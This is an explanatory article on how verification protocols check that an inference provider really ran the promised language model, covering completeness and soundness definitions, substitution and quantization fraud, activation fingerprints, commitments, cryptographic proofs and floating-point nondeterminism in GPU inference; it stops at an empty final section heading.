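# Completeness and soundness of protocols that verify a language model's output

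## What a provider claims and what a verifier can check

Protocols that verify a language model's output check where a text came from. The prover runs the model and claims that a certain text is its output. The prover is usually an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access over the internet. The verifier, which may be a customer, an auditor or another machine, checks the claim.

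A customer pays for Llama 3.1 70B, an openly published model with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then sends a prompt and gets text back. The provider may have run that model, or it may have run the 8-billion-weight version, a compressed copy of the 70B model, or the 70B model with a hidden instruction in front of the customer's prompt. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested one such instruction, which told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement whenever a user asked about health. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that a provider may skip layers, shorten the context or return a stored answer to a similar earlier request.

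Providers substitute smaller or lower-precision models mostly to save money. A 70B model's weights take up 140 GB of memory at 16 bits, the common format, and 35 GB at 4 bits, by the calculation in Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026); an 8B model at 16 bits needs about 16 GB. But Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a different variant with no intent to cheat.

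Some sellers probably cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The identity test is probabilistic, so a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and the lower benchmark scores could have other causes.

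The prover and verifier must first agree on a specification, which is the prover's promise about the weights, prompt, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. A verification protocol is complete if a prover who follows the specification passes, except with a small stated probability. It is sound if a prover who departs from the specification in a stated way passes with at most a small stated probability. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a protocol that accepts every prover is complete and one that rejects every prover is sound.

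### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In a forward pass, the computer turns each token so far into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The computer uses the last layer's activations to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token.

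Sampling turns the logits into a single token. The software divides each logit by a setting called the temperature and makes each token's probability proportional to exp(logit / temperature). If three candidates have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software takes the candidate with the highest logit. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

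The draw needs random numbers, which a computer generates from a seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gumbel-Max trick, the method that most serving software uses. The software draws one noise value per token from a particular distribution, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the logit and picks the token with the largest total. This reproduces the probabilities above exactly. If the noise values for the three candidates are 0.3, 1.6 and −0.2 at temperature 1, the totals are 2.3, 2.6 and −0.2, and the software picks the second token. Anyone with the same model and seed gets the same token. If a compressed copy had shifted the first logit from 2 to 2.4, the first token's total would have been 2.7 and the software would have picked it instead, which a verifier who knew the seed would have noticed. A much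 smaller shift would not have changed the token, because small shifts matter only when the largest totals are nearly tied.

The software then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole procedure for the next one.

All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the computer processes them in one parallel pass, called prefill. It generates new tokens one at a time, in a phase called decoding, because each depends on the one before. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that each new token takes relatively little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory. A machine that serves a single request with a 70B model at 16 bits has to read all 140 GB of weights to generate one token. Providers spread this reading across many requests by serving them together. In prefill, the machine reads the weights once for the whole text.

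Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the verifier already has the complete text. It can run the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in a single prefill and obtain the activations and logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of generation, so a check would take between a fifth and a third of the original compute.

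### Number formats

Computers can store the weights and activations at different lengths. The format fp32 uses 32 bits for each number, bf16 and fp16 use 16, fp8 uses 8, and a 4-bit format has only 16 distinct codes. Precision depends mostly on the mantissa, the part of the format that holds a number's digits. Ong and colleagues note that the mantissa has 23 bits in fp32, 10 in fp16 and 7 in bf16. Between 1 and 2, bf16 therefore has 128 steps, while fp32 has over eight million.

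Quantization converts a model's weights to a shorter number format. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, the description of an fp8 copy of the model, reports that the conversion cuts memory use by roughly half and makes the model about 1.5 times as fast on an H100, a common data-centre chip. Because quantization only rounds the weights, the copy's answers stay close to the original's, so substituting it is much harder to detect than substituting an 8B model.

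Rounding also causes problems for honest provers. The result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds the terms, so two honest runs seldom agree to the last digit. Occasionally the difference changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the texts can differ completely after that. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero, where sampling is not random, and compared the answers with those of their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The outputs never matched exactly, so a verifier who required identical text would have failed every service, regardless of what it was running.

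### Faults without fraud

Two incidents that Karvonen and colleagues cite as reasons for verification involve no proven dishonesty. One concerns Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that many other companies also serve. Users complained that it behaved differently depending on the vendor, especially in tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside program.

*K2 Vendor Verifier* describes Moonshot AI's test, which sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and measures how closely the vendor's copy agrees with Moonshot's own service on which requests get a tool call. The result is an F1 score, which combines the share of the vendor's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official calls that the vendor reproduced. Sampling is random, so the official service averaged only 84% against itself for the September 2025 version of the model, and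 Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. Karvonen and colleagues mention vendors at 61–72%. In the round of 15 November 2025, most vendors passed, but Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%.

The test cannot settle whether the low scorers ran a different model, because an honest set-up can also score low. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running the genuine weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and getting 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's service made more than 1,200. The main cause was prompt formatting. vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the prompt ended after the user's message and the model continued the conversation as plain text. With the formatting fixed, the valid calls rose to about a thousand and the F1 score reached 83.6%, a pass. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* likewise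 traces a good share of the odd benchmark results that users reported for a later version to wrong sampling settings. A protocol specification should therefore define "the prompt" as the exact sequence of tokens that enters the model, not just the words the customer typed.

The other incident happened inside Anthropic, which serves its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in August and September 2025, one of them in sampling. On Google's TPU chips, Claude's software computed next-token probabilities in bf16, while the compiler converted some of the operations to fp32. Operations that should have agreed on the likeliest token then disagreed, and sometimes that token dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had patched this in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the patch, which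 exposed a deeper fault: a fast, approximate version of the top-k step sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. They rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, ten days after deploying it, and for Opus 3 on 12 September. (The stray Thai and Chinese characters that *DiFR* attributes to this bug came from a separate misconfiguration, according to Anthropic.)

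Anthropic ran benchmarks throughout, but they didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Measuring the quality of answers is a poor way to check whether a computation followed its specification, so a verifier needs evidence about the computation itself.

### Commitments

Several kinds of evidence depend on a cryptographic commitment. The prover runs its data, such as the model's weights, through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short digest, typically 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, so a prover that has published a digest can reveal the data later but cannot substitute different data.

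A Merkle tree lets a prover reveal only part of its data. The prover hashes each piece, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, remains. To open one piece out of a million, the prover sends that piece along with about 20 digests, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. In the protocol of *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider publishes the root before the verifier picks random positions to open, so the provider can't prepare a different record after learning which positions it must open.

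A commitment prevents a prover from changing the data later, but it doesn't show that the data are correct. The threat model in *TensorCommitments* (2026) includes a prover who runs a model that needs less compute and commits consistently to the wrong run. The verifier therefore still has to compare the data it opens with something it trusts.

### The kinds of evidence

Provers can supply six kinds of evidence, which differ a great deal in what they demand of each side.

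| Evidence | What it asks of the provider | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing beyond normal service | Reference outputs from the claimed model, usually many responses |
| Text with a shared seed | Accept a seed from the client and disclose the sampling method | The weights, the full prompt and one prefill per response |
| Fingerprint of activations | Save and send a few bytes per token | The weights, the full prompt and one prefill per response |
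| Commitment to the whole computation | Record every activation, publish a digest and open random parts on request | A trusted digest of the weights and random challenges |
| Cryptographic proof | A large amount of extra computation | A trusted digest of the weights and an ordinary computer |
| Hardware attestation | Serve from special chips that sign a statement of what they loaded | Trust in the chip maker and known digests of software and weights |

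Text alone is the only evidence a verifier can collect without the provider's cooperation, and it is weak evidence against subtle changes. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its fp8 or 8-bit integer copy, and accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Detection is harder still when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that if one request in ten is diverted, no single response reveals it. Text is much stronger evidence when the provider and verifier share a seed. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with the seed fixed, more than 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the verifier, which leaves a dishonest provider little room to cheat.

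A fingerprint is a short record of activations that the verifier compares with its own recomputation. In *TOPLOC* it takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It carries much more detail than the text does, but it shows only that someone ran the text through the model. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run that answer through the large model in prefill, and send a genuine fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses this. It saves the provider less compute than skipping the large model entirely, because the provider must still run the large model's prefill.

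If the prover commits to the whole computation, the verifier can check it without a full rerun. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the verifier sends a random challenge that selects a path from an output back to the input, and the prover opens the weights and activations along that path. A cryptographic proof can convince the verifier that the stated calculation took place, without revealing the weights, but it is slow to produce. Song reports that FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system he knows of, takes 71–93 times as long per GPU to prove a response as an eight-GPU server takes for the prefill. He also reports that FlashProve proves an integer approximation of the model, which differs slightly from what providers run.

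Hardware attestation adds little overhead by comparison. For an 8B model, Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% with one. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider.

Which methods are available also depends on who the verifier is. Shared seeds and activation fingerprints work well for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt. Either the company checks itself, an auditor gets access to both, or the customer has to rely on text, proofs and attestation.

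## Stating the two guarantees precisely

The usual way to state completeness and soundness comes from the theory of interactive proofs. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff presented *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* in 1985, and László Babai presented a similar idea that year. A conventional proof is a fixed text that a reader checks line by line. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions, partly at random, then accepts or rejects. The verifier can be wrong, but only with a small probability that it knows in advance. For a statement n bits long, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of accepting a false statement and the same chance of failing to accept a true one.

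### Interactive proofs

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Trying every relabelling is impractical, since even 20 points allow more than two quintillion. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), the notes of an MIT lecture by Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, describes a faster check. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover passes 20 rounds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

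Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, give the general definitions. With c for the completeness error and s for the soundness error, they amount to this:

- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every true statement x, Pr[the verifier accepts x from P] ≥ 1 − c.
- Soundness: for every prover P and every false statement x, Pr[the verifier accepts x from P] ≤ s.

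In the graph protocol c is zero, which is called perfect completeness, and s is 1/2ᵏ after k rounds.

Completeness requires only that the honest prover succeed, while soundness covers every prover, including those with strategies nobody has thought of yet. A designer can therefore test completeness by running the honest prover many times, but can't establish soundness by trying attacks, however many fail.

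Both definitions also cover every statement, so the bounds hold in the worst case, not just on average. The probability comes from the verifier's coin tosses, and a prover who could predict them would pass every round of the graph protocol.

Repetition lowers the soundness error, as Goldreich (2008) points out in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, but it leaves completeness unchanged only when completeness is perfect. If an honest prover fails one round in a hundred and the verifier requires 20 successes out of 20, the honest prover fails the check about 18% of the time. The rounds also have to be independent. A verifier that recomputes the same response ten times on the same machine, with the same settings, mostly gets the same verdict each time.

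### The statement to prove

Gozon and Tian apply these definitions to language models by taking the statement to be "the model's output on this input is correct". Verifying a provider requires a different statement, "this output follows from this specification". If a model answers that Lyon is the capital of France and the provider ran it faithfully, this second statement is true even though the answer is wrong, so the provider should pass.

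The specification φ includes the prompt and the seed, and Run(φ) is the text it produces. Completeness means that a prover who computes Run(φ) and submits it passes with probability at least 1 − c. Soundness means that a prover who submits some other text passes with probability at most s.

Without the seed, Run(φ) isn't a single text. At temperature 1 with no top-k or top-p filter, any model can output any text, so no single response can refute the provider's claim. The verifier can only check whether many responses have roughly the right frequencies.

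A true statement about the output also needn't describe what happened on the provider's machines. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves statements about a quantized reference version of a model. A valid proof shows that the reference version yields the text, but it is not evidence that the provider ran the original floating-point model earlier. The paper separates the obligation to encode the intended model from the obligation to prevent a cheater from proving false statements about the encoded computation. A system can meet the second obligation and still prove statements about a computation other than the intended model.

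Song's guarantee for FlashProve-Next is that the provider holds a record of a computation that follows the specification. The proof does not show that a particular chip carried out the computation. He argues that the guarantee is still enough to stop cost-cutting, because producing such a record afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference.

### When an honest prover always passes

Perfect completeness is possible if the prover and verifier use the same model, the same input and the same arithmetic. A computer that repeats the same operations on the same numbers in the same order gets exactly the same result, so the verifier can accept exact matches and reject everything else. Karvonen and colleagues note that this can be done on fixed hardware with special GPU routines whose results don't depend on how many requests share the chip.

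Any of the three can differ without dishonesty:

- If the verifier holds an older version of the weights, its activations won't match and an honest prover fails.
- If the two sides format the prompt differently, as happened with vLLM, the activations differ from the first changed token on.
- If only the arithmetic differs, the discrepancies are small, but an exact comparison still fails. Between 256 and 512, for example, bf16 can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from the left gives 256, because 257 rounds back down both times, while adding the two ones first gives 258.

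The parties can fix the first two problems by agreeing on a digest of the weights and on the exact sequence of tokens. The third is harder because providers use different chips and software, and the verifier usually can't control the order in which they add numbers, so it has to accept any result within some tolerance. An unusual honest run may fall outside that tolerance, so completeness is no longer perfect. Soundness is also weaker, because a cheat that changes the numbers by less than the tolerance passes every time.

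When completeness allows some error, it matters who chooses the prompts. Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts that magnify rounding errors to make honest providers fail verification. A low failure rate on typical prompts wouldn't protect a provider from that. Song's target, which includes such prompts, is that an honest service should fail to produce a proof for at most one response in 2²⁰.

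A target that strict is hard to test. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of computation, mostly matrix multiplications, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.6 per million blocks. A proof at his default settings checks 315 samples. If each sample failed at that rate, an honest provider would fail on about one response in 2,000, far more often than the target allows. Meeting the target therefore depends on his assumption that the serving software always stays within its stated rounding limits.

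### Three classes of soundness

Few protocols for language models can guarantee soundness against every prover. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Pranay Anchuri and colleagues, therefore defines soundness separately for three kinds of cheating.

In their set-up, M is the promised model, q is a query, and the trace is the list of all activations M computes on q. A test reads a few entries of the trace the prover submits, compares them with M's true weights, and accepts or rejects. Their completeness condition, which they call correctness, is perfect, meaning that the test accepts the honest trace with probability 1 for every model and every query.

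For soundness they need to say when an output is wrong. They choose a measure of distance, Δ, and a threshold, δ. An output y is wrong only if it lies further than δ from M(q). For a language model, M(q) is the list of next-token probabilities rather than a piece of text. The scheme is sound with error ε if

Pr[ Δ(M(q), y) > δ and the test accepts the trace ] ≤ ε,

where M and q come at random from stated distributions. The three classes differ in what the prover may submit. M′ stands for a substitute model, which comes from a distribution of its own.

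| Class | Claimed output y | Submitted trace |
|---|---|---|
| Other-model soundness | M′(q) | The true record of M′ running on q |
| Strong other-model soundness | M′(q) | Anything the prover can construct that ends in M′(q) |
| Full soundness | Anything | Anything the prover can construct that ends in y |

Full soundness implies strong other-model soundness, which implies other-model soundness, because each notion allows the prover fewer options than the one before. The paper also defines versions that use commitments. These hold only against provers with realistic computing power, since a prover with unlimited power could find two sets of data with the same digest. Anchuri and colleagues claim other-model soundness for the models they tested, based partly on a theorem about how far apart the traces of different models lie. They leave full soundness for language models open.

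The provider who writes with a small model M′ could still send genuine activations from the large one. If the output is the text, strong soundness covers this case but other-model soundness does not, because the trace didn't come from M′. Under the literal definitions, the provider has done nothing wrong, because the trace ends in the large model's true probabilities at every position and the definitions don't cover how the provider picked the tokens. For the same reason, they don't cover a wrong temperature or seed.

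Other-model soundness also doesn't cover a provider who runs the right model but adds a hidden instruction to the prompt, because its definition assumes both models run on the same query. Full soundness covers any change to the prompt that changes the output by more than δ.

The threshold δ can exclude the most tempting fraud, running a quantized copy of the promised model, from the soundness guarantee. Suppose the promised model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the quantized copy gives them 66%, 25% and 9%. If δ corresponds to a shift of five percentage points, the copy's output doesn't count as wrong, and a test that always accepts it is still sound. Anchuri and colleagues say that their method catches quantized and distilled copies if the outputs differ enough on typical queries. They defend the threshold by arguing that many applications can tolerate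 small deviations. That argument is less reasonable for a customer who paid for 16-bit weights than for one who wants good answers.

The error ε is also an average over queries. If one query in a thousand concerns drug doses, a provider could cheat on all of those with no risk of detection, behave honestly otherwise, and still satisfy ε = 0.001. Gozon and Tian illustrate the same distinction with a patient considering a risky procedure, who cares less about an average mortality of 1 in 100 than about whether they will be the one who dies. The average over models can cover as few as two, since the definitions allow a "distribution" that contains one honest model and one substitute. To estimate the thresholds in practice, Anchuri and colleagues recommend trying a varied set of perhaps five to ten substitutes and keeping the smallest differences found.

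The formula bounds the probability that the output is wrong *and* the test accepts it. If a substitute model's output is further than δ from the promised model's on only 1% of queries, even a test that accepts everything satisfies ε = 0.01. A designer should therefore also measure how often the test accepts wrong outputs. The paper uses a similar measure to estimate the test's error. It counts only the traces that differ from the honest one by more than a threshold, and runs the test about 50 times on each.

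### Verification as a hypothesis test

Karvonen and colleagues state the problem in the language of statistics. The verifier chooses between two hypotheses:

- H0: the provider followed the specification φ, and any discrepancies come from benign noise.
- H1: the provider departed from φ in some way.

The verifier recomputes the provider's responses, scores each token by how far it departs from the recomputation, and combines the scores of many tokens into one number, S. It rejects the batch if S exceeds a threshold τ. The completeness error is Pr[S > τ] when H0 is true, and the soundness error is Pr[S ≤ τ] when H1 is true.

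The verifier can measure the completeness error directly. It runs the specification on trusted machines, collects scores from honest batches and sets the threshold τ so that, say, 1% of the scores exceed it. If the honest runs come from several types of chip, the pooled runs determine how much noise counts as benign.

H1 has no such single error rate, because it includes every other model, prompt, temperature and seed. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection separately for four wrong configurations and two versions of a simulated sampling bug, and found that detection varied among them. With one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a mixed pool of honest hardware, their standard score detected 4-bit quantization but couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. In this framework, a soundness error of, say, 2% is therefore meaningful only for a specified departure.

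A hypothesis test accounts for noise, which the perfect correctness condition of Anchuri and colleagues leaves out. To allow for noise in their own experiments, they suggest a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, where the theory would permit zero. But a measured detection rate describes a provider who made a particular change and then behaved normally, rather than one who has studied the test and adapts to it. This is close to other-model soundness.

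### False positives

Researchers in this field use "false positive" in opposite senses. Karvonen and colleagues count a flagged provider as a positive, so their false positive is an honest provider whom the verifier flags. Ong and colleagues count an honest sample as a positive and an altered one as a negative, so their false positive is a cheater who passes.

Confusing the two conventions for "false negative" can reverse the meaning of a result. Ong and colleagues list zkLLM, a system that produces cryptographic proofs, with a false negative rate of 100% on hardware whose arithmetic varies between runs. They mean that every honest run fails verification. Under the other convention, the same figure would mean that zkLLM misses every cheater.

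Anchuri and colleagues use "false positive" and "false negative" for the same event. They warn early on that a simple version of their test is prone to "false positives", meaning that it accepts wrong outputs. In the pseudocode in their appendix, they label the acceptance of a wrong trace a "False Negative".

"False rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid the problem, because they name what the verifier did.

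| Event | Clear name | Ong and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest prover fails | False rejection (completeness error) | False negative | False positive |
| A dishonest prover passes | False acceptance (soundness error) | False positive | False negative |

### Reading a claimed guarantee

Four questions expose most of the gaps in a claimed guarantee:

1. Which deviations does it cover, and how large must they be?
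2. Which provers does it cover, and what may they submit?
3. Over which models, prompts and machines does it hold, and is the error per token, per response or over the life of the service?
4. Did the authors prove it or measure it, and if they measured it, on how many trials?

Song's soundness guarantee covers responses in which at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, is outside the rounding tolerance, or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. It holds even if the provider is fully malicious and makes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts to get a favourable set of random checks. Over the whole life of the service, the probability that any such response passes is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Song proves this bound under stated cryptographic assumptions, and separately measures how much bad computation each money-saving trick produces.

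A provider who corrupts just under half of the computation in every response always passes, as Song acknowledges. Lowering both thresholds from a half to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a proof would need about 6.6 times the resources.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for networks of independent machines, does less well. It claims completeness in the sense that honest runs pass except with a probability of, for example, 0.001, provided that rounding noise stays within the calibrated tolerance, and that condition is the difficult part. Its soundness claim is that the chance of false acceptance is "negligible", meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as a security parameter λ grows. Commitments can have this property, but the protocol also relies on statistical tests of the model's internal numbers, and a slightly altered model that stays within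 the tolerance will pass those tests however large λ is.

The abstract of *TOPLOC* reports that the method detects unauthorized changes to models, prompts or precision "with 100% accuracy", and that the tests produced no false positives or negatives. Both measured error rates were therefore zero. Accuracy is an awkward measure in general because it merges the two errors and depends on how common cheating is. If 990 of 1,000 providers are honest, a verifier that accepts everyone is 99% accurate.

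The deviations tested were a swap among four models, three hidden instructions, and bf16 arithmetic checked by a verifier expecting fp32. "Precision" therefore doesn't include the more profitable switch from bf16 to fp8. The paper's limitations section says that the margin for that switch is small and that detecting it reliably may require matching hardware and software. It also lists minor prompt edits and slight fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the weights) as much harder to detect. Because the prover in the tests submitted the true record of its own run, the results support at most a claim about other-model soundness.

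The prompts came from UltraChat, a public collection of chat dialogues, and nobody tried to make them difficult. The error rates were measured rather than proved. The tests across different chips used 400 prompts, and zero failures in 400 independent trials is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 0.75%. Ong and colleagues also chose their thresholds after looking at some of the same error statistics, which normally makes a result look better than it is. That probably matters little for the hidden instructions, because the threshold was 38 mismatches out of 128 values, while honest runs had at most 28 and runs with a hidden instruction had at least 67.

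A more exact claim is that, on ordinary chat prompts, *TOPLOC* accepted every honest run and rejected every run with one of these changes, as long as the prover submitted its real activations.

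## Making sure that honest provers pass

Ong and colleagues tolerate small numerical differences so that honest provers pass. A designer can instead make the prover and verifier compute exactly the same numbers. This removes the tolerance that a cheater could exploit, but it requires the two sides to match many details of their hardware and software.

### Why two honest runs differ

Because of rounding, a sum depends on the order of its additions, and a small term can be lost when large ones cancel. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in fp16, a format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but fp16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the result is rounded to −65,504 and the total is 0.

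Most of a model's computation consists of sums with thousands of terms. A GPU can split each sum among parallel workers and combine their partial sums. A kernel is the program that does this for one operation. Serving software has many kernels for the same operation and picks one based on the size of the job, so it may split the same sum differently from one run to the next.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the variation comes mainly from batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together, and not, as people often assume, from workers finishing in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. With a single request, the software may split each long sum among several workers to keep the chip busy, but with hundreds of requests it can give each sum to one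 worker. A customer's numbers therefore depend on how many other customers are active at that moment, which neither the customer nor the verifier can see.

The order in which workers finish does matter for "atomic" additions, where each worker adds to a shared total as soon as it is ready. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found these additions only in certain kernels for weights quantized to integers. They made the outputs of Kimi-K2-Thinking unrepeatable, as well as those of one quantized version of Qwen3-8B until Cankaya switched it to a different kernel. A specification can forbid such kernels.

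Several other choices change the order or precision of the sums:

- **GPU type.** Tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small blocks of numbers, add in a way that is fixed in the chip and differs between designs. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two GPUs. The A100 returned 0.0020, which is correct, and the L40S returned 0.
- **Automatic tuning.** Some software tries several kernel settings and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of GPU. It chose the same setting on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes, and a repeat on a single GPU changed one of the nine choices.
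- **Parallelism.** Tensor parallelism splits each layer's sums across several GPUs, so the number of GPUs affects the order. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU whole layers and leaves the sums alone.
- **Prefill or decoding.** Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the logits that vLLM computed while generating text with those from a prefill of the same tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 53 of 384 pairs matched exactly. Every verifier that relies on cheap prefill runs into this difference.

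Mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, can magnify the noise. They contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, and the two runs then use different weights. Karvonen and colleagues add that if experts have limited capacity, the expert a token is sent to can also depend on what other customers have sent.

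### From a rounding error to a different text

Rounding noise rarely changes a given token, but the chance that it changes at least one grows with the length of the response. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

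All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. For his birthplace, 992 then gave "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". After a split like that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the differences are no longer rounding errors and can keep growing.

Differences in hardware and batch size can affect the quality of an answer as well as its wording. Cooper and colleagues summarize a study by Yuan and colleagues, who ran models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, diverged between combinations on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens. On a set of competition maths problems, accuracy varied by up to 9% and output length by up to 9,000 tokens.

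### Removing the noise

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote them for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens), the three operations that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, the lab used one kernel setting for every matrix shape, even where another would be faster.

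Attention was harder because the number of earlier tokens keeps growing. An ordinary kernel divides the earlier tokens evenly among a varying number of workers, so 1,000 tokens might become four groups of 250 at one time and a different number of groups at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size instead. With groups of 256, 1,000 tokens always become three full groups and one of 232. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Feynman test with the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

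The batch-invariant kernels were slower. One GPU running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with these kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes to generate text with ordinary kernels, check it periodically against a deterministic replay and roll back when the two disagree, so that only the requests that need determinism require the extra work.

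Later papers report smaller slowdowns. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but controls the shapes of the batches they receive, and achieves 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic kernels add about 1.8% to response time on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. These figures come from different models, workloads and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They suggest that a provider can avoid a slowdown as large as the one in Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, which its engineers had made little effort to optimize.

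Designers should use the word "deterministic" carefully, because a server whose numbers don't depend on batch size can still give different numbers when other conditions change. Qin and colleagues call an inference system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random-number generator get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both runs reach. The model, software and hardware must be the same, but the rest of the server's workload may vary.

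Qin and colleagues then tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on an H200 GPU. With Llama 3.1 8B, it matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B and the attention kernels that vLLM normally selects, it matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. It matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons between generation and prefill, so a protocol that required exact matches between the two would have rejected honest Gemma providers almost every time. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they support the tests with a computer-checked proof. Vosti generates text 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than ordinary vLLM.

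Determinism in this sense helps completeness but says nothing about correctness. A system that made the same mistake every time would satisfy the definition.

Batch-invariant kernels also don't make different types of GPU give identical results. Cooper and colleagues address this with ReproFuse, which avoids tensor cores and does the arithmetic in fp32, using standard instructions that give the same result on every chip. Its matrix multiplications matched bit for bit on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. Attention still runs on ordinary code, so a whole model's results aren't guaranteed to match. Avoiding tensor cores can also make the computation much slower, since Badash and colleagues put them at ten or more times the speed of the alternative for some calculations.

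### Replaying an ordinary run exactly

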